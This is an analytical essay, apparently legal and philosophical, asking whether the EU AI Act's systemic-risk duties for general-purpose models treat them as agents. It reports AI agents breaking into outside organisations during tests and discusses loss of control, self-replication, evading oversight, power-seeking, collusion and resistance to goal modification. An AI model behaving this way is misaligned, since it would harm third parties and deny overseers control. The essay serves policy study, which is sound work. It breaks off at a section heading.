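# Whether regulating the systemic risk of general-purpose AI models treats them as agents

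## Rules for uses and rules for models

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and has applied in stages since then. Under most of the Act, as under older product law for toys and lifts, a company's duties depend on what its product is for. The chapter on general-purpose AI models instead requires developers of the most capable models to look for dangers in the models themselves and reduce them, whatever anyone later uses the models for. One such danger is that humans lose control of a model. Critics argue that this duty tacitly treats the model as an agent with tendencies or goals of its own. Defenders reply that it is a familiar kind of safety law.

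### Models, systems and providers

A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently do many distinct tasks and that companies can build into many products. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are the best-known examples. The legal definition, which Springlex's *Article 53 Obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* reproduces, mentions one common way of making such models, which is to train them on a large amount of data "using self-supervision at scale". In self-supervised training, the model learns to predict parts of the data from other parts, without human-written labels. The duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a model or system and places it on the market. A company that does this free of charge is still a provider.

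An AI system is a working product made from a model by adding an interface, instructions, and perhaps access to data or tools. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that runs on GPT models. The Act's definition of a system, in Springlex's *Article 3 Definitions*, uses more agent-like vocabulary than its definition of a general-purpose model. A system operates with "varying levels of autonomy" and infers, "for explicit or implicit objectives", what outputs to produce. Those words apply to a program that ranks job applications as much as to a chatbot, and neither "autonomy" nor "objectives" appears in the definition of a general-purpose model. The definitions therefore give little support to the view that the Act attributes goals only to its most powerful models.

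### Two triggers for a duty

A use-based duty depends on what an AI system is intended or used for. Article 6 takes this approach, classing a system as high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, is itself such a product, or has an intended purpose within the areas listed in Annex III (with exceptions for some minor tasks). Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists recruitment, creditworthiness, education, critical infrastructure, law enforcement and migration among these areas. The provider of a high-risk system must, among other things, manage its risks, document it, and design it so that a person can oversee it.

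The provider's stated purpose matters a great deal here. For safety components, a recital to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, states that a system has a safety function only if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Software that the provider intends only for convenience is not a safety component, even if someone installs it in a lift.

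A model-level duty arises from what a model is or can do, before anyone has fixed a particular use. Some of these duties, in Articles 53 and 54, apply to general-purpose models however capable they are. The rules on systemic risk, in Articles 51, 52 and 55, matter most here. They depend on a model's capability, meaning what it can do when someone prompts and equips it to. A general-purpose model falls under these rules if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models, so the threshold rises as the leading models improve.

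It is also hard to apply directly, so under Article 51(2) a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), unless its provider shows otherwise. A chip performing a million billion operations a second would take about 300 years to reach that number. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the European Commission, the EU's executive, can amend the criteria as the technology develops, and a provider can argue under Article 52 that its model presents no systemic risk because of its particular characteristics. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. The Commission's *General FAQ* acknowledges that its guidelines on these rules are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority.

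Training compute is a crude proxy for capability and doesn't measure what a model tends to do. A docile model and one prone to deceiving its users fall under the same presumption if training them took the same amount of computation. The threshold therefore doesn't treat models as agents, and a critic who says the rules do must show this from the content of the duties.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations and sells access to it, and a software firm uses that model to build a tool that ranks job applicants. The firm is now the provider of a high-risk system, because recruitment is on the Annex III list, and the developer is the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk. If the firm drops recruitment and sells a recipe assistant instead, its high-risk duties disappear but the developer's duties stay the same. If the firm keeps the recruitment tool but switches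 to a small model trained with a hundredth of the computation, the recruitment duties remain, but the extra duties of Article 55 do not apply to the small model unless the Commission designates it. If the small model is still a general-purpose one, its provider has only the basic duties, such as documentation. Roughly speaking, the Act makes the firm responsible for a biased ranking of applicants and the developer responsible for the model's ability to help someone break into a hospital's network.

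The two triggers are harder to separate elsewhere in the Act. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The Omnibus recitals apply the ban both to systems that their makers intend for this purpose and to systems for which such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and whose providers lack adequate safeguards. The test of a reproducible outcome depends on what a system reliably does, whatever its maker intended, and it would be strange to read it as a claim about an image generator's aims.

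### Systemic risk and the four duties

Article 3(65) of the Act, reprinted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, defines systemic risk as risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", from the model into products other companies build on it. The definition does not distinguish harm a person causes on purpose from harm nobody intended.

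Every provider of a general-purpose model has to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. For models with systemic risk, Article 55(1) adds four duties, which Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) sets out in brief:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
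- assess possible systemic risks and mitigate them;
- keep track of serious incidents, report them and address them;
- protect the model with adequate cybersecurity.

The article does not name the risks, but the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, damage to fundamental rights, and incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials.

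Much of the detail comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025. The AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, organised the drafting process, and independent experts wrote the text with comments from AI companies, academics and civil society groups. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Here, "the Code" means only the safety and security chapter. In the Code, loss of control means humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

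Signing the Code is voluntary. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. A company that does not sign must still comply with the Act and show the Commission another adequate means of meeting its duties under Article 55. Signatories that follow the Code get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty.

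### Where enforcement stands

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025). The Commission's powers to enforce the duties date from 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model, order corrective measures and impose fines. The fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026).

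The Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Its recitals cite late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities as reasons. In the invented case above, the developer already answers to the AI Office, but the recruitment firm's high-risk duties do not begin until December 2027.

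The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials examine a model closely. They can request access to its weights (the numbers that training produced), its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it, up to the level of access that the provider's own employees have. They can require the provider to switch off logging so that it cannot track what they do. In urgent cases, they can keep a model off the market on a provisional finding of infringement. All of these orders go to the provider, while the model is the object being examined and has no duties.

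So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 and asked providers of models with systemic risk extra questions about Article 55. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August, but the earlier date is more likely right, because Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies had received them.

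The inquiry intensified in October, after AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into outside organisations during tests over the summer. According to the European Commission, the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts that advises the AI Office, held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, and that the AI Office found these insufficient and then sent formal requests. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission wanted further details about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. As of early December 2026, the Commission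 does not appear to have opened formal proceedings against any model provider or fined one.

It is also legally uncertain whether the Act covers these cases. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the Act excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Constantin cites lawyers who think this puts testing outside the Act's scope. But Article 55 extends to risks that stem from a model's development, and the exclusion cannot easily cover a model that was already on sale when the test went wrong. If the lawyers are right, the duty to prevent loss of control does not apply to testing, which is where the summer's incidents happened.

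### Dispositions, goals and agents

Reports of the incidents tend to describe the models as agents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) refers to "rogue models", and the Swiss report *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, from cash.ch, describes the AI Office as checking that models do not launch cyberattacks "auf eigene Faust", roughly "on their own initiative". In the same report, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, sounds more like a product regulator. She said that industry warnings that AI might wipe out humanity could be marketing, but that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. Neither way of talking about models settles whether the law treats them as agents.

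A disposition is a property that shows under certain conditions, as a glass's fragility does when someone drops it. A goal-directed system adjusts its behaviour to bring about some outcome, whether or not it has a mind; a thermostat is a simple example. A responsible agent is a being with beliefs and aims whom others can hold to account for what it does.

The Code has its own terms for the features of a model that can give rise to risk. Besides capabilities, it lists propensities, which are a model's tendencies to show some behaviour, and affordances, which are what a model's set-up and surroundings, such as its access to tools, let it do. "Propensity" is the problematic term because it could mean only a disposition or imply something closer to a want.

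Defenders of the rules read the duties modestly, as guards against misuse and accidents. Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with a model, and accidents are unintended harms that result from error, malfunction or poor design. Critics answer that a duty to keep a model under control makes little sense unless the model might in some way work against its controllers, so the law assumes a contested theory of machine minds. If the duties make sense only for a thing with aims, a legislator who thinks language models have none has a reason to repeal them. That legislator can keep them, without settling whether a machine can want anything, if they make sense for anything with dangerous dispositions.

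## The argument that model-level duties presuppose an agent

The critics' case turns on where the Act locates the danger. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. When lawmakers require someone to mitigate a risk, the duty shows where they take the danger to lie.
2. Use-based duties place the danger in a purpose that people choose, such as ranking job applicants.
3. The duty to guard against loss of control applies before anyone has chosen a use, and the danger needs no ill-meaning user.
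4. So this duty places the danger in the model's own dispositions.
5. The dispositions in question are ones that only an agent can have.
6. So the law treats the model as an agent.

No one appears to have published the full argument. It is a reconstruction from several authors who each accept one or more of the steps but do not draw the conclusion.

### Where the steps come from

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, come close to stating steps 2 to 4. They write that high-risk applications create dangers through specific deployments, whereas models with systemic risk can pose threats through their underlying capabilities, "regardless of intended use". A system that evaluates job candidates is high-risk, on their account, but the model beneath it may be dangerous as early as its training, when it develops capabilities that could enable deception or a way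 round safety measures. They also worry about an AI system that "escapes control to pursue its own goals", but they don't attribute that worry to the EU legislature. They want to borrow from the law on nuclear energy, aviation software, healthcare and cybersecurity. They compare an AI takeover with a reactor meltdown, but a reactor operator's liability doesn't depend on treating the reactor as an agent.

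In *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act*, Khutsishvili (2025) also states step 4, but as a complaint. She objects that the Act treats systemic risk as "an intrinsic property of models" and so neglects the institutions and settings that determine whether harm occurs. She does not think the Act treats models as agents. In her view, it avoids the ideas of alignment and control altogether. That is hard to reconcile with Recital 110 in the Act's preamble, which mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

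The argument most similar to this one as a whole is in Faroldi's *Agentic AI and the Limits of Risk-Based Regulation* (2026). Faroldi directs a research centre on reasoning and AI at the University of Pavia and served on a working group for the Code. He observes that the Act's high-risk rules require an intended purpose while its rules on general-purpose models do not, and he calls some of the Code's sources of systemic risk "recognisably agentic", including the capability to evade human oversight. These observations supply much of steps 2, 3 and 5.

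Yet Faroldi's conclusion is close to the opposite of step 6. He reads the law as still treating these models as products, whose providers must foresee harms and then rely on measures such as filtering inputs and outputs. He thinks this will fail for systems that plan and act over long periods, and he proposes that future law treat sufficiently autonomous agents "more like normative subjects than like products", which means addressing rules to them directly. If that would require a reform, the present Act does not address rules to them directly.

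Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, also find the Act ill-suited to agents, because legislators designed it for conventional AI systems before agents were widely used. It is therefore hard to claim that legislators had agents in mind. A critic can still say that they built in an assumption without noticing it, hence the word "tacitly" in the claim that models are treated as agents. But that word can cover several quite different claims.

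### Three meanings of "tacitly treats as an agent"

One reading of the argument, which can be called the rationale reading, is that the reasons for the law hold only if models have goals. On this reading, the duty to guard against loss of control would be pointless if models had no goals, just as a duty to guard against witchcraft is pointless if there are no witches. Only this reading gives a legislator who doubts that models have goals a reason for repeal.

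The prediction reading is weaker. It holds that regulators and providers have to predict a model's behavior as if it had goals, whether or not it has any. A chess player who says the computer "wants" to exchange queens is predicting its next moves and need not believe anything about its mind.

On the standing reading, the law gives the model its own legal standing, with duties, rights or liability. The European Parliament raised a similar idea in a 2017 resolution on robotics, but the AI Act did not adopt it.

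None of the six steps supports the standing reading, because every duty they mention falls on the provider. The rationale reading depends on step 5, because steps 1 to 4 could show at most that the danger lies in the model itself, and the same is true of unstable chemicals, which are not agents. Step 3 gives the prediction reading some support, though how much depends on whether assessors can forecast a model's behaviour without assuming it has goals.

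Often they can, and Faroldi's own proposal for measuring the risk of agents is an example. He defines risk as a property of a "policy–environment pair", where the policy is the rule by which a system selects its actions. One of his two measures adds up the constraints the system might violate, weighting each by the probability of a violation. Suppose a coding agent wrongly deletes a file in 2 percent of runs and contacts an outside server in 0.1 percent, and the assessor also scores severity, at 5 for the deletion and 100 for the contact. The risk per run is then 0.02 × 5 + 0.001 × 100 = 0.2. Nothing in this sum refers to what the agent wants. If the operator cuts off network access, the second term disappears and the risk halves, although the model is unchanged.

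However, the method needs a closed setting in which testers can estimate the probabilities, and Faroldi thinks they cannot do this for truly general agents. Step 3 helps the critic here, because before anyone has chosen a use, an assessor does not know which setting the model will end up in and may have to reason from what the model seems to be trying to achieve. But this is a point about the assessor's methods, and it leaves open whether the model is trying to achieve anything.

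It also leaves open whose goal it would be. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) distinguish goal autonomy, which only the human user has, from solution autonomy, the freedom the AI is given to choose the means. On their account, an agent might break free of its constraints because they hinder it in reaching a goal the user set. Regulators might therefore have to predict a model's behaviour as goal-directed without supposing that it has goals of its own. Reed and colleagues also warn that comparing agents to a firm's employees can mislead, since an agent's tolerance for risk may be very different from its user's.

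A law that openly regulated agency would look different from the Act. Boddy and Joseph (2025) propose such a law in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*. They would measure a system's agency by how rigid its preferences are, how independently it operates and how persistently it pursues a goal, and regulators could then cap it by law. The Act's articles contain no such measure. The closest provision is Annex XIII, which lists the criteria for designating a model as one with systemic risk. As Kierans and colleagues point out, these criteria include the model's level of autonomy, along with its number of parameters and whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users.

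### Use-based duties cover malfunction too

Step 2 is at best half right. The risk-management duty, as reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 9*, covers risks that arise when people use a high-risk system as its provider intended. Suppose a recruiter uses an applicant-ranking tool exactly as its manual instructs, and the tool marks down everyone with a gap in their employment. No user has misbehaved, and nobody chose that outcome. The harm comes from how the tool is disposed to respond to certain inputs, and Article 9 requires the provider to look for this disposition and, as far as technically feasible, remove or reduce it through design.

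Other provisions concern the system's internal workings even more directly. Under the European Commission's *Article 15*, high-risk systems must be as resilient as possible to "errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system or its surroundings. If a system keeps learning after sale, its provider must also address feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs and the bias can grow even when everyone uses the system properly.

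The definitions also allow for harm that is no one's fault. Under the European Commission's *Article 3*, a malfunction can be a serious incident if it leads, even indirectly, to an outcome such as a death or serious damage to property, whether or not anyone is at fault. Even "reasonably foreseeable misuse" can result from a system's interaction with other AI systems. The duty to report serious incidents also exists on both sides of the supposed divide between systems and models. Article 73 imposes it for high-risk systems and Article 55(1)(c) for models with systemic risk, as draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) notes.

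The contrast in step 2 is therefore one of degree. An assessor of a high-risk system can work out which faults matter from the system's intended purpose, and Article 9 requires tests against metrics and thresholds that suit that purpose. An assessor of a general-purpose model has no such guide and has to look for dangerous behaviour across many possible settings, which is harder but is the same kind of work. If a disposition to mark down people with employment gaps does not make the recruitment tool an agent, a duty to search a model for dangerous dispositions cannot by itself make the model one.

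### From "no bad user" to "the model's own dispositions"

Step 3 is true of the trigger, since a model can fall under the systemic-risk rules before anyone builds a product on it. It is less true of the assessment that follows. Article 55(1)(b), in the text that activemind.legal reprints, covers risks that may stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of a model, all of which people do. According to Recital 110, influences on systemic risk include conditions of misuse, access to tools, the provider's release strategy and the possibility of removing guardrails. A provider cannot assess any of these without some idea of how people will use the model.

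The other half of step 3 holds up. The recital presents "intentional misuse" and "unintended issues of control" as alternatives, so a loss of control can count as a systemic risk even if every user means well. On an explanatory page, the European Commission goes a little further and refers to control over "autonomous general-purpose AI models". That adjective gives critics little support, because autonomy is part of the Act's definition of every AI system, even the simplest.

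Step 4 doesn't follow from this. The danger may lie outside the model even if it does not lie in a user's bad purpose. In Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", an apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water, and the house floods because he has forgotten the word that would stop the broom. The broom only does what he told it to do. Pagallo (2025), in *LLMs meet the AI Act*, uses the apprentice to represent people who cannot control a situation they created.

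Legal scholars disagree about where the Act puts the danger. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, criticise the Act for sometimes reducing the source of risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models, whereas research on financial crises looks at how the parts of a system interact. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, thinks that systemic risk under the Act comes both from within a model and from its interaction with the society around it. The text gives some support to each view. The definition of systemic risk refers to a model's high-impact capabilities, while the recital adds other factors, such as tools and release strategy. A fair reading is that the Act places the danger partly in the model.

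Under the definition, even that part is mostly a matter of capabilities. A capability is a disposition in the broad sense philosophers use. A model's ability to find flaws in hospital software belongs to the model as much as anything does, yet it may stay hidden until a person with a purpose asks for it. So a critic could be right about all of step 4 and still be far from showing that the model is an agent.

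Step 1 has its own weakness, because lawmakers often place a duty on whoever can prevent a harm, even if the harm begins elsewhere. They require car makers to fit seat belts, although drivers cause many crashes, because the maker can protect the people in every car it builds. A model provider is in a similar position, since many products are built on one model. Carey, drawing on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, connects risk with decisions, and on that view a duty to mitigate a risk falls on someone whose decisions could change the outcome. The critic can answer that Article 55 explicitly requires providers to assess the "sources" of systemic risks, so where the risks begin does matter legally. This is a good answer, but it depends on which sources providers must look for.

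### The comparison with online platforms

The EU had already created a similar duty for online services, which hardly anyone regards as agents. The Digital Services Act of 2022 (DSA) regulates online intermediaries, and its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Palumbo (2026) explains in *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation* that these rules require companies to assess and mitigate the systemic risks that stem from their services' design, functionality or usage, with a new assessment at least once a year. The risks include the spread of illegal content and damage to fundamental rights, elections and public health. Hacker and colleagues note that the DSA focuses particularly on recommender systems, the software that selects what each user sees next, and that it recognises behavioural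 addiction as a harm.

Steps 1 to 4 fit this law about as well as they fit the AI Act. The duty depends on a service's size, regardless of its purpose. It applies even without a malicious user, since a video feed can keep a teenager awake until three in the morning without anyone intending harm. It also requires the company to examine how the service itself works. By the critic's reasoning, the EU has placed the danger in the platform's own dispositions, but nobody seems to infer that the EU regards Instagram as an agent.

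The duty would make just as much sense for a feed in a fixed order that had the same effect on teenagers, so it does not depend on the recommender system being goal-directed. A critic might still call the system goal-directed, at least in the way a thermostat is, because it adjusts its selections to keep people watching.

Palumbo argues that the systemic-risk duties in the DSA and the AI Act form a single regulatory approach, citing recital 118 of the AI Act. Under that recital, a very large platform that builds a model into its service and meets its DSA duties is presumed to meet the corresponding duties under the AI Act. If those duties rested on a theory of machine agency, it would be odd for ordinary platform-safety work to satisfy them.

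However, the presumption has an exception for significant systemic risks in the model that the DSA does not cover. Loss of control probably falls under this exception, since the DSA's list of risks contains nothing like it. The laws also differ in what makes a risk systemic. The DSA applies its strictest rules to platforms because of their reach, whereas a model with few customers can still pose a systemic risk because of its capabilities. Critics can fairly say that the comparison between the laws does not extend to the duty they object to.

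But then only the particular danger that providers must look for sets that duty apart. Laws that nobody reads as a theory of agents also have early triggers and cover a product's inner workings, so the form of a model-level duty cannot support the argument. The critic must rely on the duty's content, specifically on step 5 and the tendencies that the Code tells providers to consider.

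## What the European rules say about the model itself

The texts that set out what providers must look for differ in legal force. The Act's articles bind providers. Its recitals, the numbered explanations in the preamble, help courts and officials interpret the articles but create no duties. The Code is voluntary. Words that suggest an agent hardly appear in the articles on general-purpose models, appear occasionally in the recitals and are common in the Code, so the critic's best evidence comes from the text with the least legal force.

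### The duties in Article 55

Article 55(1)(b), as reprinted on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources". The Act does not define "sources", which could include contaminated training data, a careless release, a stolen copy of the weights or a tendency in the model to ignore instructions. The article does not single out such tendencies, but a provider could hardly argue that it excludes them, because it covers risks that stem from a model's development, and training gives a model its tendencies.

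The other duties treat the model as something that people work on. In adversarial testing, the tester acts as the adversary. The cybersecurity duty covers both the model and its physical infrastructure, so it treats the model, like the servers, as something that could be stolen.

Specialists disagree about how to read even these provisions. *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP* finds two interpretations of the Act's definition of systemic risk, which differ on where the risk originates. Hacker and colleagues find it confusing that the Act defines systemic risk separately from the rule that classifies models. They conclude that the stricter duties apply only if a model has high-impact capabilities and also poses a systemic risk in the defined sense. Carey argues that the Act builds uncertainty into the law instead of resolving it.

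The Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026) introduces the first scholarly commentary devoted to these provisions. In it, the commentary's general editor, Christoph Winter, says that many of the most consequential provisions have more than one reasonable interpretation. A critic who thinks the articles tacitly adopt a theory of machine agency is therefore more certain of their meaning than the scholars who study them.

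### Objectives in every AI system

The binding text does attribute "explicit or implicit objectives" to machines, but to all AI systems alike. Recital 12, which appears with the Act's definitions in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *EU AI Act & UK AI Principles Navigator*, adds that these objectives "may be different from the intended purpose". For example, the maker of a spam filter intends it to keep junk mail out of inboxes, but training adjusts it to make as few mistakes as possible on messages that people have labelled. If nearly all of those messages are in English, the filter can score very well on its training objective and still let Portuguese junk mail through.

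The Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the definition of an AI system describe implicit objectives as goals that nobody has stated but that an observer can deduce from a system's behaviour or underlying assumptions. An official who applies this description has to interpret a machine's behaviour as directed at some result, which fits the prediction reading of the critic's argument. The description does not support the rationale reading, because the same definition covers the spam filter, and nobody's reasons for regulating a spam filter depend on what it wants.

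Recital 12 also makes misalignment sound less exotic. Legislators had already accepted that, for every AI system, the result its training rewards can differ from the purpose its maker has in mind. They described autonomy just as plainly, as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement". A machine can be autonomous in this sense and still do exactly what its owner wants.

### Control and self-replication in Recital 110

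Recital 110, which the European Commission reproduces, first lists harms such as major accidents and the disruption of critical sectors, then factors that influence them, and then turns to control. It includes loss of control and self-replication among the dangers to which "international approaches have so far identified the need to pay attention". The legislators were passing on a concern that others had raised, and they did not explain why a model might escape control.

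The recital links problems of control to "alignment with human intent", and the only intent that phrase mentions is human. If someone asks a coding agent to free up disk space and it deletes the only backup, the deletion is out of line with human intent whether the agent misread the request, was rewarded in training for finishing tasks quickly, or in some sense had an aim of its own. The same would be true of a failure large enough to count as a systemic risk.

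The recital comes closest to describing an agent where it mentions "risks from models of making copies of themselves" and of training other models, because the model acts and no person is mentioned. But computer worms also copy themselves. The Morris worm spread to thousands of computers in 1988, and people could see that it was dangerous without attributing desires to it.

### Complaints that the Act overlooks agency

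Khutsishvili thinks the Act avoids the ideas of alignment and control. She quotes Recital 110 in support, but her quotation ends one sentence before the words on control. Her complaint is fair for Article 55, which mentions neither alignment nor corrigibility (a model's readiness to accept correction or shutdown). It is much less fair for the Code, which defines loss of control partly as losing the ability to modify or shut down a model. She also objects that the Act assumes a causal link between a model's capabilities and systemic risk without demonstrating one. If she is right, the Act contains an unproven theory about models' capabilities, not their aims.

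Gardhouse and colleagues also think the Act makes tacit assumptions, but ones almost opposite to what the critic describes. They think it assumes that people can draw a clear boundary around a system or model when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards, and that responsibility can be divided among well-defined human roles. These assumptions work tolerably for conventional AI but badly for agents.

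Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of a small shop in Anthropic's office that the company's model Claude ran as an experiment. Claude sold metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them, and at one point proposed to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. The problems were spread over weeks of decisions, and no single output accounted for them. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the accuracy requirement in Article 15, which applies to high-risk systems, suits programs such as image classifiers, because a tester can compare each answer with the correct one. A tester can't do this for the decisions involved in running a shop, which have no set of correct answers.

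If they are right, the Act treats agents too much like image classifiers. The critic can reply that a law may treat something as a product in nearly all its provisions and as an agent in one. That is possible, but the critic then has to find that provision. Article 55 is so unspecific that the critic has to look in the Code, which Gardhouse and colleagues themselves find better suited to agents. They note that its list of risk sources includes adaptive learning and collusion with other AI systems, and that providers must test models with the tools and surrounding software that turn a model into an agent.

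### The Code's legal weight

Commentators disagree about what following the Code achieves. Gardhouse and colleagues write that it gives a provider a presumption of conformity with the Act. The Commission would then have to assume that the provider complies unless it could show otherwise.

The wording of Article 55(2) does not support them. It says providers "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance until a European harmonised standard appears. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards body adopts at the Commission's request. Article 55(2) grants a presumption of conformity to providers that follow these standards, but not to those that follow codes. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) likewise acknowledged in its preamble that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance".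 Following the Code is evidence of compliance, probably strong evidence, but the Commission can still find a breach.

This matters for the critic's argument in two ways. First, a provider that has not signed the Code can meet its duties without using the word "propensity", so the law does not depend on the Code's vocabulary. Second, the Code's wording reflects more than its drafters' opinion, because officials have accepted it. The AI Office and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, had to assess whether the Code was adequate, though no parliament voted on it.

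### Capabilities, propensities and affordances

Appendix 1.3 of the Code, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists potential sources of systemic risk, which Article 55 does not. The list is not exhaustive, but it names 37 sources, made up of 14 capabilities, 10 propensities, and 13 affordances and other factors. The glossary defines a source as a factor that might give rise to systemic risk alone or in combination with others.

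Risk often depends on a combination of capabilities, propensities and affordances. For example, a model might be able to find flaws in hospital software (a capability), tend to probe any system it encounters, even when no one has asked it to (a propensity), and have an internet connection supplied by its provider (an affordance). Removing any one of the three would greatly reduce the danger of an unprompted break-in, but only the propensity raises the question of what the model is inclined to do.

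Several of the capabilities sound like those of an agent, including a model's ability to operate autonomously, plan far ahead, reason about itself, evade human oversight and replicate itself. But a burglar could use the ability to evade oversight for his own purposes by ordering a model to hide from its monitors.

Autonomy also appears among the affordances, where the "degree of model autonomy" is an example of the level of human oversight. In that sense, people give a model more autonomy by supervising it less. The word "motivation" occurs once in Appendix 1.3, where it refers to the motivation of malicious people who might misuse a model.

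The Code describes propensities as "inclinations or tendencies of a model to exhibit some behaviours or patterns". It lists these ten:

- misalignment with human intent;
- misalignment with human values, such as disregard for fundamental rights;
- a tendency to use capabilities in harmful ways, for example to manipulate or deceive;
- a tendency to "hallucinate", to produce misinformation or to obscure where information comes from;
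- discriminatory bias;
- unreliable performance;
- lawlessness;
- "goal-pursuing", harmful resistance to goal modification, or "power-seeking";
- "colluding" with other AI models or systems;
- poor coordination or conflict with other AI models or systems.

"Inclination" can suggest a wish, but "tendency" need not, and the Code gives the two words as alternatives. Bias, unreliable performance and poor coordination are common in software that nobody would call an agent. For example, two navigation apps coordinate poorly when they send all their users down the same side street. The Code counts such faults as propensities, so the category as a whole cannot imply agency, and a critic who says the Code treats models as agents has to argue from particular propensities on the list.

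The item that most helps the critic's argument is harmful resistance to goal modification, because a model must have a goal in some sense before anyone can modify it. Suppose an operator tells a scheduling agent to stop minimising cost and start minimising delays, but the agent keeps choosing the cheapest option. It still adjusts its behaviour to bring about the old outcome, so it is goal-directed in the sense that a thermostat is. The word "harmful" is needed because providers want a model to resist some changes of goal, such as a stranger's attempt to talk it out of its safety instructions. This item supports step 5 of the argument, but only for the undemanding kind of agent that needs no mind.

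### How much the propensities count

Propensities matter less in the Code than their place in the list suggests. Before releasing a model, a signatory must decide whether each systemic risk is acceptable, and for loss of control it must use risk tiers to do so. Under Measure 4.1, signatories define these tiers by capabilities and "may additionally incorporate model propensities". A signatory could therefore define a tier by a model's ability to copy itself to an outside server without help, and leave out whether the model tends to do so.

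Defining the tiers by capabilities would be odd if the duty made sense only for models with goals. The critic can answer that the Code also requires the tiers to be measurable, and that the drafters may have preferred capabilities because they are easier to measure. This is plausible, but it doesn't settle what the drafters' deeper reasons were.

Signatories also cannot ignore a model's propensities. They must take the whole risk analysis into account when they decide, and describe the model's propensities in their report to the AI Office. If the model develops materially different propensities after release, that can be grounds for reviewing the provider's safety framework.

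When the Code explains how to address an undesirable propensity, it treats the propensity much like a manufacturing defect. Measure 5.1 gives the example of "unfaithful chain-of-thought traces", in which the reasoning a model writes out before answering does not reflect how it reached the answer. The measure suggests filtering or cleaning the training data that might produce them.

Measure 7.1 suggests an agent more strongly. Each report must specify how the provider intends the model to operate, including the principles it should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions and which topics it should refuse. We usually expect people to follow principles and refuse requests, but in practice the specification gives assessors a standard to compare behaviour with. If it requires the model to ask before deleting files and the logs show that it deleted files without asking, the assessor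 can record misalignment with human intent without deciding whether the model intended anything. The specification thus serves some of the functions that an intended purpose serves for a high-risk system.

### Quotation marks and earlier drafts

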